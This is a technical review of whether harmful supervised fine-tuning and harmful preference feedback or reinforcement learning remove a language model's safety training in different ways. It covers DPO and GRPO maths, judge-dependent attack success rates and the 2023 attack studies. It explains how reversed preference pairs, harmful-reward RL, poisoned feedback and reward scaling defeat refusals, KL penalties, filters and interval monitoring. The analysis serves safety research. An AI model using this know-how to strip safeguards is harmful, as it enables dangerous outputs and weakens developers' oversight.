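# Harmful fine-tuning and harmful feedback: whether they undo a language model's safety training in different ways

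## Safety training and the two ways later training can undo it

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They then train it further to refuse them, producing a safety-tuned model. This tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the same adjustable numbers that store its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Any later training changes those weights again and can remove the refusals.

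Later training can undo a model's safety training in two ways. A trainer can show the model harmful answers to imitate, or can give it feedback that ranks harmful answers above safe ones. Researchers know far more about imitation. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists 23 attacks in a summary table, and only three use preference learning or reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether the findings from the other twenty apply to harmful feedback, and the answer depends on how each kind of training works.

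### How a model learns to refuse

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that applies to all the methods below. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while another answers the question as asked, completely and in an organised way.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce the refusal, word by word, when given the request. The compliant answer isn't used. Repeating this over many requests teaches the model a general habit of declining. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) counts SFT among the earliest safety methods and names two weaknesses: someone has to annotate the data, and the result depends on what the dataset covers.

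Preference learning uses both answers. A rater reads the request, compares the two replies and marks the better one. The marked pair is called a preference pair. The rater has to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to write one. In the work of Dai and colleagues, crowdworkers ranked each pair twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The refusal should win on harmlessness, and the compliant answer should win on helpfulness because it does more of what the user asked. The label therefore depends on what the rater is asked to judge, and an honest rater who thinks only about helpfulness will produce a label that teaches the model to comply.

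Developers can train a language model on preference pairs in two ways. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a single score, which is higher for the kind of answer that raters preferred. They then train the language model to earn higher scores, in a loop that *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) breaks into four steps. The language model writes one or more answers to a request. The reward model scores them. The training algorithm calculates how much better or worse each answer did than a baseline, such as the average of the other answers to the same request. It then adjusts the language model's weights to make the better answers more likely. The next round starts with new answers from the updated model. Researchers call this on-policy training because the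 model learns from text it has just produced, whereas in SFT the text is fixed before training begins.

A reward model only approximates what raters want, and with enough training a language model may learn to give bad answers that score well. Developers therefore often keep a copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's word-by-word probabilities move away from those of the reference model. Someone trying to undo safety training normally starts from a safety-tuned model, so the reference model refuses harmful requests and the penalty pulls the model being trained back towards refusal, unless that person leaves the penalty out.

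*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes direct preference optimization (DPO), the newer method, as a simplification of preference-based training. DPO has no separate reward model and does not generate new answers during training. It trains directly on the stored pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. In its usual form, DPO is therefore not on-policy. It learns from fixed text, as SFT does, but also from comparisons, as RLHF does, so it does not fit neatly into a simple contrast between imitation and feedback.

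Developers combine these methods, commonly using SFT first and preference learning afterwards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as a default part of many training pipelines. It also describes a variant in which human raters are replaced or supplemented by another AI system that follows a written set of principles. "Feedback" here covers both human and AI feedback.

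SFT, RLHF and DPO don't check whether the demonstrated or preferred answer is the safe one, so the same training code can also teach a model to comply with harmful requests. SFT does this when a harmful demonstration replaces the refusal with a compliant answer. RLHF and DPO do it when the labels on a preference pair are swapped, so that the compliant answer is marked as preferred.

### Three kinds of harmful feedback

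Harmful feedback is any preference label or reward that ranks a harmful answer above a safe one. Three different practices fit this definition, and the literature sometimes conflates them. For example, Huang and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Yi and colleagues as reinforcement learning on "reverse preference data", but their own table lists its preference method as DPO, which uses no reward model and no newly generated answers.

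Yi and colleagues used reversed preference pairs, in which the harmful answer to a request is marked "preferred" and the refusal is marked "rejected". The attacker prepares the pairs in advance, and their text stays fixed throughout training. A person or a model has to write the harmful answers first.

In harmful-reward RL, the attacker supplies dangerous requests and a scorer that gives more reward to more harmful answers, and the model under attack writes the answers itself. Feng and colleagues ran this attack with a set of harmful requests and a moderation model as the scorer. They needed no written answers, which they consider a major practical advantage over harmful demonstrations.

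Poisoned feedback is harmful feedback that makes up only part of a larger, otherwise sound pool. Each item may be the same reversed pair as before, but thousands of honest labels now push the model the other way, so the share of bad labels matters most. If the developer uses RLHF, the bad labels also have to corrupt the reward model before they can affect the language model.

Who can supply which kind depends on how much of the training a person controls.

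| Who supplies it | Reversed preference pairs | Harmful-reward RL | Poisoned feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of open weights | Yes | Yes, given a scorer and enough computing power | Possible, but pointless for someone who controls the whole dataset |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Where the service accepts preference data | Where the service offers reinforcement learning and the customer can shape the reward | Yes, by mixing bad pairs into an ordinary upload |
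| Contributor to a feedback pool | Only as part of the pool | No | Yes |

Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads them can choose the training algorithm, the data and the size of the KL penalty without going through a provider. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who has open weights and the resources to fine-tune the model, but not to repeat the developer's later training from scratch.

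In a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights and customers train the model through an interface. Huang and colleagues assume that the customer controls only the uploaded data, while the provider chooses the algorithm and settings and may filter the upload. Feng and colleagues assume that the customer also submits configurations, and they point to services from OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines that sell reinforcement learning. This difference matters for harmful feedback because a reward can be a setting or a program as well as a file of examples, so a filter that checks examples may not apply to it.

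People who contribute ratings to a shared pool have the least control, whether they are paid raters or users whose ratings a developer collects for training. They can mislabel answers but cannot pick the algorithm, see the rest of the pool or decide when training stops. The harm can also be unintentional. Huang and colleagues consider customers who unknowingly upload harmful data more common than deliberate attackers. A similar case in feedback is the honest rater who judges answers only on helpfulness.

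### Attack success rate and harmful score

Studies of all these attacks mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, according to a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Many papers on fine-tuning report a "harmful score" instead, and Huang and colleagues found that this name covers several measurements. Some teams run a moderation model over the answers and report the share it flags, which is effectively an attack success rate. Others have GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, and others search the answers for set strings of words.

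An experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, shows most clearly how much the choice of judge matters. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group jailbreaks with poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, but a jailbreak works through the prompt and doesn't change the weights. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, collected answers from two models under a jailbreak and gave the same answers to eight automated judges. For the 520 answers from Llama-3, the success rate was 1.9% according to one classifier, 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool and 5.0% according to a human annotator. For Llama-2, the same classifier gave 4.4% and the moderation tool gave 3.5%. Llama-2 was therefore the more vulnerable model according to the classifier, and Llama-3 according to the moderation tool,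 while the annotator saw little difference between them.

Some of this was error, because the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Some was disagreement about what counts as harm, since the classifier let through many of the fake news stories and fake reviews that the annotator counted as harmful. And some came from the cutoff applied after the answers were rated. With one judge's ratings on the 1-to-5 scale, counting every answer rated 3 or higher gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only the 5s gave 1.3%. Wan and colleagues cite the 5s-only convention from a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, one of the founding studies of harmful fine-tuning, so the problem arises within this literature.

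Large effects still appear when the judge changes. The same experiment included a much stronger attack, which removes the internal signal that a model uses to refuse, and all eight judges ranked it far above the jailbreak, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. The human labels came from a single annotator and covered only the jailbreak answers, so they are more a reference point than a ground truth. *ShallowDefend* (2026) similarly reports that the judges it compared broadly agree on what a successful attack looks like but disagree on a substantial fraction of individual answers.

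The score also depends on which requests are in the test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts filed under political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. A sensible response can therefore be marked as a failure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit harm such as violence, so the mix of subjects in a test set also affects the score.

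An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request one time in a hundred. A study that samples one answer will almost always record a refusal, while one that samples 392 answers and counts the attack as successful if any of them is harmful will record a success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a paper that gave its own attack that many tries and a rival attack only one.

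When one judge scores two equally harmful models, the measured rates of harmful answers can differ even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems each give harmful answers half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rate is 46% for the system where the judge mostly misses harmful answers, and 60% for the one where it mostly flags harmless ones. The paper sets fine-tuning attacks aside as needing a different setup, but the arithmetic involves only the answers and the judge, so it also holds for fine-tuned models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's answers do perform worse on another's.

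Errors by the judge can distort a comparison of harmful demonstrations with harmful feedback. A model that has imitated a set of demonstrations tends to write like them, while a model trained by reinforcement learning tends to write whatever its reward model scores highly. A judge may err differently on the two styles. If the judge resembles the reward model, it may even favour the second style, because that model was trained to score well on a similar measure. A percentage from a paper on demonstrations therefore cannot be compared directly with a percentage from a different paper on feedback. The most useful evidence comes from studies that ran both kinds of training on the same model and tested both resulting models on the same requests, with the same number of tries and preferably more than one judge.

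### Four tests of a "fundamental" difference

The training code alone shows that the two routes differ. Whether they differ fundamentally depends on where the differences appear, and differences in one place are fairly independent of differences in another. Different learning rules can produce much the same model, and two models can refuse equally rarely even though one attacker had to write hundreds of harmful answers and the other wrote none. The comparison therefore needs four separate tests.

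1. Does the learning rule differ? The test is whether feedback changes the weights in a way that imitation of a well-chosen set of answers would not, or whether it amounts to imitation with extra steps.
2. Must the attacker supply something different? Harmful answers, labels on existing answers and an automatic scorer cost different amounts to obtain, and a provider has different chances of noticing each.
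3. Does the resulting model differ? Two models with the same attack success rate may be unequally competent at the harmful task, or may have kept different amounts of their general ability. They may also differ inside, since, as *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* points out, a model that has stopped refusing may still represent the fact that a request is harmful.
4. Do the same defences hold? A defence built and tested against harmful demonstrations may stop harmful feedback as well, or it may rest on something that only SFT does. For a developer about to publish weights, or a provider about to offer reinforcement learning to customers, this test has the most immediate consequences.

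## What demonstrations, preference pairs and rewards each teach

Every kind of training described so far adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer asked for. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If harmful feedback teaches something that harmful demonstrations do not, the difference must appear in these losses and gradients.

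For a given request, p(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer y, and q(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it.

### Imitating a written answer

For a demonstrated answer y, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is

SFT loss = −log p(y)

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so p(y) is the product of the tokens' probabilities and log p(y) is the sum of their logarithms. The loss is zero if the model is certain to write y and grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. It depends only on p(y), with no reference model, rejected answer or measure of how good y is. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions.

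### Learning from comparisons

To learn from preference labels, the trainer needs a rule that connects them to scores. RLHF and DPO normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

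A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If w is the preferred answer in a pair and l the rejected one, the loss for training a reward model is

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

RLHF then trains the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(y) − β × KL(p, q)

KL(p, q) is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the answers that the model writes, and β sets the price of drifting from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

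p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β.

To get DPO, Rafailov and colleagues solve that equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same request, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the result into the reward-model loss leaves a loss that contains no reward model at all:

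DPO loss = −log σ(s(w) − s(l)), where s(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y))

The quantity s(y) is the implicit reward, and it is high for answers that have become more likely than they were in the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model brings the KL constraint into the loss implicitly. With ∇ for the gradient, one DPO step moves the weights in the direction

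β × σ(s(l) − s(w)) × (∇log p(w) − ∇log p(l))

The term ∇log p(w) is the SFT step on the preferred answer, and −∇log p(l) is an SFT step on the rejected answer, taken in the opposite direction. The factor in front is large while the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks once the order is right. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor. If a preference pair is reversed, so that the harmful answer is preferred to the refusal, DPO therefore trains the model toward the harmful answer and away from the refusal in the same step.

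### Learning from scores on the model's own answers

With r(y) now standing for the scorer's rating, reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

average of r(y) × ∇log p(y), over answers y that the model has just written

Researchers call this the policy gradient. It is again the SFT step, multiplied by the reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the step less noisy without changing its average. It also gives answers that score below the baseline a negative multiplier. The popular algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates it with a second network, while REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other answers to the same request.

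Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes a group of answers to one request, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, a study of harmful reinforcement learning through a commercial service, write a simplified form of its loss. With the minus sign of the SFT loss written out, it is

GRPO loss = average over the group of A × (−log p(y)), where A = (r(y) − group average) / group standard deviation

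Since −log p(y) is the SFT loss, simplified GRPO is SFT on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group average. Suppose the model writes four answers to a dangerous request, three refusals that a harmful scorer rates 0 and one compliant answer that it rates 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the compliant answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the compliant answer somewhat more strongly than SFT would, and lowers the probability of each refusal by a smaller step.

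The simplified loss leaves out three parts of the full algorithm: a correction for answers written by a slightly older version of the model, a cap on how much one update can change the model, and the KL penalty. None of these turns a positive weight into a negative one.

The methods still differ in who writes the answers and whether a weight can be negative. All four combinations of these two properties exist.

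| | Weights never negative | Weights can be negative |
|---|---|---|
| Text fixed before training | SFT | DPO |
| Text written by the model during training | Rejection fine-tuning | Policy gradient with a baseline, including GRPO |

In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a scorer filters out the low-scoring ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. An attacker could use this method with a scorer that favors harmful answers, without writing any answers themselves, even though the loss is plain imitation. Demonstrations and feedback are therefore less distinct mathematically than their names suggest.

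Negative weights can be effective on their own. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 result on reasoning tasks in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched ordinary reinforcement learning. The probability removed from wrong answers moved to plausible alternatives. SFT has no equivalent, because it can make a refusal less likely only by making something else more likely.

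### One request with two possible answers

A small example shows what model each method eventually produces. Suppose a safety-tuned model can only refuse or comply with a dangerous request, and it refuses 99% of the time. Let f be the share of demonstrations that comply, for SFT, or the share of labels that rank compliance above refusal, for preference learning. β is 0.1, and training continues until the model stops changing.

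In SFT, the average loss is −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p), where f is the fraction of demonstrations that comply and p is the model's probability of complying. The loss is lowest at p = f, and the starting probability of 1% doesn't affect where that minimum is.

In preference learning, the Bradley–Terry model turns a share f into a reward gap of log(f/(1 − f)). Putting that gap into the RLHF solution gives

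odds of compliance = (1/99) × (f/(1 − f))^10

The 1/99 is the odds of compliance in the reference model, and the exponent 10 is 1/β. At f = 60%, for example, (60/40)^10 is about 58, so the odds are 58/99 and the model complies 37% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that RLHF and DPO have identical optimal models whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds.

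| Share of the signal favouring compliance | Compliance after SFT | Compliance after RLHF or DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 60% | 37% |
| 70% | 70% | 98% |

SFT raises compliance roughly in proportion to the share of harmful demonstrations. A mixture with 1% harmful demonstrations leaves the model unchanged, and one with 40% raises compliance fortyfold. Preference learning has almost a threshold effect, with compliance going from 10% to 90% as f, the share of labels favouring compliance, rises from about 56% to 66%. The model is unchanged when f is 50% and becomes safer than it was at the start when f is lower, so compliance is only 0.02% when f is 40%.

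Rafailov and colleagues want something other than imitation partly because a model that imitates its data repeats claims about as often as they appear there. Their example is a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. With preference labels, a modest majority of raters can decide which answer the model learns to favor, even when that answer is harmful.

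The threshold becomes sharper as β falls. The share needed for even odds of compliance is 99% at β = 1, 61% at β = 0.1 and 51% at β = 0.01. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the limiting case, where there is no penalty and an answer that 51% of raters prefer takes all the probability. The paper focuses on bias against minority opinions. It shows that a strongly lopsided reference model can pass its bias on to the trained model even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, and it calls the extreme form "preference collapse". In a safety-tuned model, this inherited bias is useful because it helps preserve the tendency to refuse.

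Harmful-reward RL has no share f, because the scorer sets the reward gap directly. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.46 in favour of the compliant answer makes it as likely as the refusal, and a gap of 1 gives 99.6% compliance. If the attacker drops the penalty, any gap in favour of compliance eventually gives 100%. If a provider fixes β but lets customers choose the size of the reward, customers can still weaken the penalty's effect by scaling up the reward, because only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters. GRPO prevents this particular workaround by dividing by the standard deviation, which puts all rewards on the same scale.

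### The size of the first step

The table above gives only end points. How quickly the model reaches them depends on the gradient, and the simplest way to compare gradients is by how fast each method changes the log-odds of compliance, log(p/(1 − p)), at the start of training.

- One harmful demonstration pushes with strength 1 − p, which is 0.99.
- One reversed preference pair pushes with strength β/2, which is 0.05. At the start, the model and the reference model are the same, so the implicit rewards are equal and σ(0) = 1/2.
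- On-policy RL pushes with average strength p(1 − p) times the reward gap, which is 0.0099 times the gap. The KL penalty adds nothing yet, because its gradient is zero until the model has moved.

RL is slow to teach a model to comply with harmful requests when it almost never does so, because RL can only reward answers the model produces. Here the model complies once in a hundred tries. With GRPO and groups of eight answers, 92% of the first groups contain only refusals. All eight answers then get the same score, so every weight is zero and the group provides no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the push from groups that include a compliant answer, but the average first push is still only about 0.026 regardless of the reward gap, far below 0.99. Feng and colleagues base a defence on the same fact, by making the model's answers to harmful requests less varied.

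The raw sizes of the pushes don't predict training time well, because trainers choose a different learning rate for each method and common optimizers rescale gradients. How each push changes with p, the probability of compliance, is more informative. If stronger safety training had lowered the starting p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the push from a demonstration would still be almost exactly 1 and the push from a reversed pair would still be 0.05, but the push from RL would fall by a factor of about a hundred. In this example, the stronger safety training is a real obstacle only to an attacker who uses RL, which relies on the model's own answers.

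The obstacle weakens as training proceeds, because p(1 − p) grows until p reaches 50%, where it is 25 times its starting value. If all three methods follow their gradients at the same small step size, every signal favours compliance, the reward gap is 1 and the RL run has no KL penalty, then DPO and RL each take about nineteen times as long as SFT to reach 50% compliance. DPO spends about half of that time getting from 1% to 10%, and RL spends nearly nine-tenths of it covering the same range. A harmful-reward run could therefore look ineffective for most of its length and then succeed quickly, which matters to anyone who monitors training by testing the model at intervals.

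### When every label favours the harmful answer

The table stops at f = 70%. At f = 100% the formula for preference learning breaks down, because the Bradley–Terry model can fit a unanimous preference only with an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal model then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, since no finite KL penalty can offset an infinite reward gap. They say the penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

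This is normal for reversed preference pairs, which usually carry a single label each. Nothing in the DPO loss keeps a model trained on such pairs from becoming fully compliant, and the main limit is that the trainer ends the run.

Labels can also be unanimous by chance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that even when 80% of raters would prefer one answer, a handful of labels may all favour it. With three labels, this happens about half the time. If the dataset is small or has few labels per comparison, the method then treats a real but moderate preference as an absolute one.

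They expect RLHF to suffer less from this in practice. Developers regularise the reward model and stop its training early, so the gap it learns stays finite and the KL penalty keeps some of its force. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. This is correct, but the two-answer example suggests that the protection is weak. With β = 0.1, compliance stays under 50% only if the fitted gap is below 0.46, which corresponds to just 61% agreement among raters under the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model that has learned unanimous labels at all well will have a much larger gap.

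Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also propose a fix, identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces the reward with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also presents IPO as a remedy for overfitting in methods that rely on the Bradley–Terry model. In the two-answer example, if both answers are compared equally often and every label favors compliance, IPO settles at 60% compliance when β = 0.1 and at about 3% when β = 0.5. DPO leads to 100% at both values. The choice of loss therefore determines whether the KL penalty can protect a model from one-sided harmful labels, but this helps only when the provider, rather than the attacker, chooses the loss.

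### What the two-answer example leaves out

The example treats one request in isolation. In real training, a model that learns to comply with one request becomes more likely to comply with similar ones, and a reward model generalises in the same way. In most preference datasets each pair has one label, so f is either 0 or 100% for any single pair, and a figure such as 60% can only be an average over requests that the model treats as alike. The threshold should appear where harmful and honest labels concern the same kind of request. It is of little use for a pool where the harmful labels all concern a subject that the honest labels never cover, since f is then close to 100% for that subject even if it is tiny for the pool. Likewise, a demonstration dataset with 2% harmful examples and 98% recipes has an f of 100% on dangerous requests.

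Real training also stops long before convergence. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) made a single pass through the data in their ordinary, harmless DPO runs. They tracked 300 test pairs and recorded the step after which the implicit reward reliably favoured the preferred answer. Some pairs reached this point almost immediately and others only after more than 900 steps, in much the same order across models and random seeds. A run that stops early therefore leaves some pairs fully learned and others unlearned. None of their experiments involved refusals, so we can't tell from their work whether reversed pairs would count as easy or difficult.

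The last simplification is that the model has only two possible answers, so any probability the refusal loses goes to compliance. A real model can write an enormous number of different answers. The 1% is the total for all the compliant ones, so any particular compliant text has a tiny probability. Xiao and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1.

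When a model can give many different answers, a negative weight on a refusal no longer guarantees that it will comply. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers in a pair, so it falls even when both become less likely, as long as the refusal's probability drops by a larger factor. The freed probability can go to evasions, nonsense or a different refusal. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens in real attacks. SFT is more predictable because it always raises the probability of the demonstrated text.

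### SFT and preference learning as one family

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 go further than noting similarities and treat all these methods as versions of one rule. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) uses a scheme that it credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). Every method takes the SFT gradient for each token and multiplies it by a "gradient coefficient", and the methods differ in the coefficient and in the source of the text. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, break the update into four interchangeable parts:

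- the gradient of the answer's probability, which is the same for every method;
- the advantage, meaning how good the answer is, which is always 1 in SFT and can be negative in RL;
- a probability that the update divides by;
- a mask that switches off updates that could destabilise training.

Their table of methods does not include DPO, but a DPO step fits the looser scheme with coefficients. The preferred answer gets a positive coefficient, and the rejected answer gets a negative one of equal size.

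Jiang and colleagues, crediting Wu and colleagues (2025), say that SFT on a demonstration has the same average gradient as on-policy RL with a particular reward. The reward is 1/p(y) when the model writes the demonstrated answer exactly, where p(y) is the model's probability of writing it, and zero otherwise. In the two-answer example, compliance has a probability of 1%, so the reward is 100. With a reward of 1, the average push from RL is only 0.0099, because the model complies once in a hundred tries. A reward of 100 raises it to 0.99, which equals the push from a harmful demonstration. SFT's push at the first step is therefore a hundred times as large as RL's entirely because of this implicit reward, which is largest for the answers the model is least likely to give.

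Researchers working on ordinary tasks see that hidden reward as a flaw and have tried to remove it. Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by its probability, which cancels the 1/p. If the compliant answer in the example is treated as a single token, it would then push with strength 0.0099, the same as RL with a reward gap of 1. A model can therefore imitate fixed text and still learn slowly from unlikely answers. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly criticizes SFT for giving the same coefficient to examples the model has mastered and those it cannot yet solve. The coefficient is the same, but the step still shrinks with mastery, as the 1 − p in the example shows. The paper proposes using the model's current success rate as a baseline, which also brings SFT closer to RL.

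This work partly answers the question about learning rules by showing that imitation and feedback change the weights through the same mechanism. For each piece of text, both multiply the same gradient by a number. Their effects can still differ, because that number and the choice of text determine where training ends and how fast it gets there. SFT, DPO and RLHF all update the weights this way, but a 40% harmful signal gives 40% compliance with SFT and 0.02% with DPO and RLHF.

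Lv and colleagues also conclude that SFT and RL can share a single objective without intrinsic conflict. Their objective adds a reward term to a term for staying close to the demonstrations, and a trainer can optimise the sum. This conclusion is about the form of the objective, and the two terms can still conflict on particular data. If the demonstrations are refusals and the reward favours harmful answers, the terms push the model in opposite directions, and whether it keeps refusing depends on how much weight the trainer gives to each.

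The equivalence with a special reward also has a practical limit. It holds on average over every answer the model could write, and the model gets the reward only for an exact match. A model would practically never match an answer several hundred words long, so an attacker could not reproduce SFT by running RL with this reward. Anyone able to compute the reward would already have the harmful text and could simply train on it. Harmful-reward RL is useful to an attacker because its scorer gives a high reward to any sufficiently harmful answer, however it is worded.

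## What is known about fine-tuning on harmful demonstrations

Four teams published much the same result between early October and early November 2023. Each trained safety-tuned models on dangerous requests paired with compliant answers. The models then complied with most of the dangerous requests in a test set, including ones that weren't in the training data.

Yi and colleagues published their study of reversed preference pairs in the same week as the first two of these, so research on imitation did not begin much earlier than research on preference learning. But in Huang and colleagues' table of attacks, the next attack to use preference learning or reinforcement learning did not appear until September 2025, almost two years later.

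### The four studies of 2023

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang et al., 2023) reports fine-tuning attacks on eight open-weight models from five organisations, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), released a day later, reports attacks on the smallest Llama 2 chat model and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could be fine-tuned only through OpenAI's service. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), released at the end of the month, covers the largest Llama 2 model. Its attack used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In November, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang et al., 2023) reported an attack on GPT-4, the most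 capable model of the time.

| Study | Model | Harmful examples | What counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | 100 | Answers that broke the safety rules, with a manual check | 0–25.5% | 98–99.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Answers that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harm | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | As above | 0.3% | 50.0% |
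| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Not published | Answers that were not refusals | 5% | 99.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Answers that a human judged fully or partly harmful | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The rows use four different measures, so they don't show that GPT-4 was harder to attack than Llama 2 70B. Some of the "before" figures are also uncertain. The 6.8% for GPT-4 is four answers out of 59, and Zhan and colleagues thought three of those four requests might not break OpenAI's rules. But a rise of 50 to 99 percentage points is far too large for the choice of judge to explain.

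Surprisingly few harmful examples can undo safety training. Yang and colleagues estimate that the safety training of the Llama 2 chat models used about 100,000 examples, and 100 were enough to undo it. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, the larger of their two Llama 2 models broke the rules on 93% of test questions. This rose to 99.5% with 100 examples and 100% with 500. Qi and colleagues note that their attack with ten examples updated the weights of Llama 2 only five times. The SFT loss helps explain this, because strong safety training does little to weaken the first updates from a harmful demonstration.

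The damage also spread well beyond the training examples. Yang and colleagues measured the near-100% figures on three subjects they had left out of training. They trained only on English data, but when they translated the test questions, the attacked Llama 2 model broke the rules on 98.5% of them in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

The loss of refusals did not extend fully to every kind of request, though. Lermen and colleagues also tested 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from their training data. Their totals imply that the model still refused about a dozen of these, compared with five of the 783 requests on other subjects. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder requests, and their fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten directly. It answered the other six only after further prompting, which did not work on the original GPT-4.

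### What later work confirmed and revised

The basic result from the 2023 models has held up on newer ones. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025; a different Yi from the one behind the 2023 preference study) trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google, on sets of 1,000 examples. Most examples in each set were of an ordinary task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the rest were harmful demonstrations. They then gave the model 1,000 harmful requests and counted the answers that a safety classifier flagged.

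| Harmful share of the training data | Flagged answers | Accuracy on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 94.2% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 94.0% |

Nearly all the damage comes from the first hundred harmful examples. The two-answer example predicts this, because the sentiment data contains no dangerous requests and so does not reinforce refusal. The example also predicts that compliance will keep climbing towards 100%, but it stalls at about 54%. Some of the test requests may have answers that the classifier wouldn't flag from any model, or the training may have been too gentle. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

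If a filter removed four in five of the harmful examples from the 25% mixture, the remaining data would be close to the 5% mixture, and the share of flagged answers would fall only from about 54% to about 35%.

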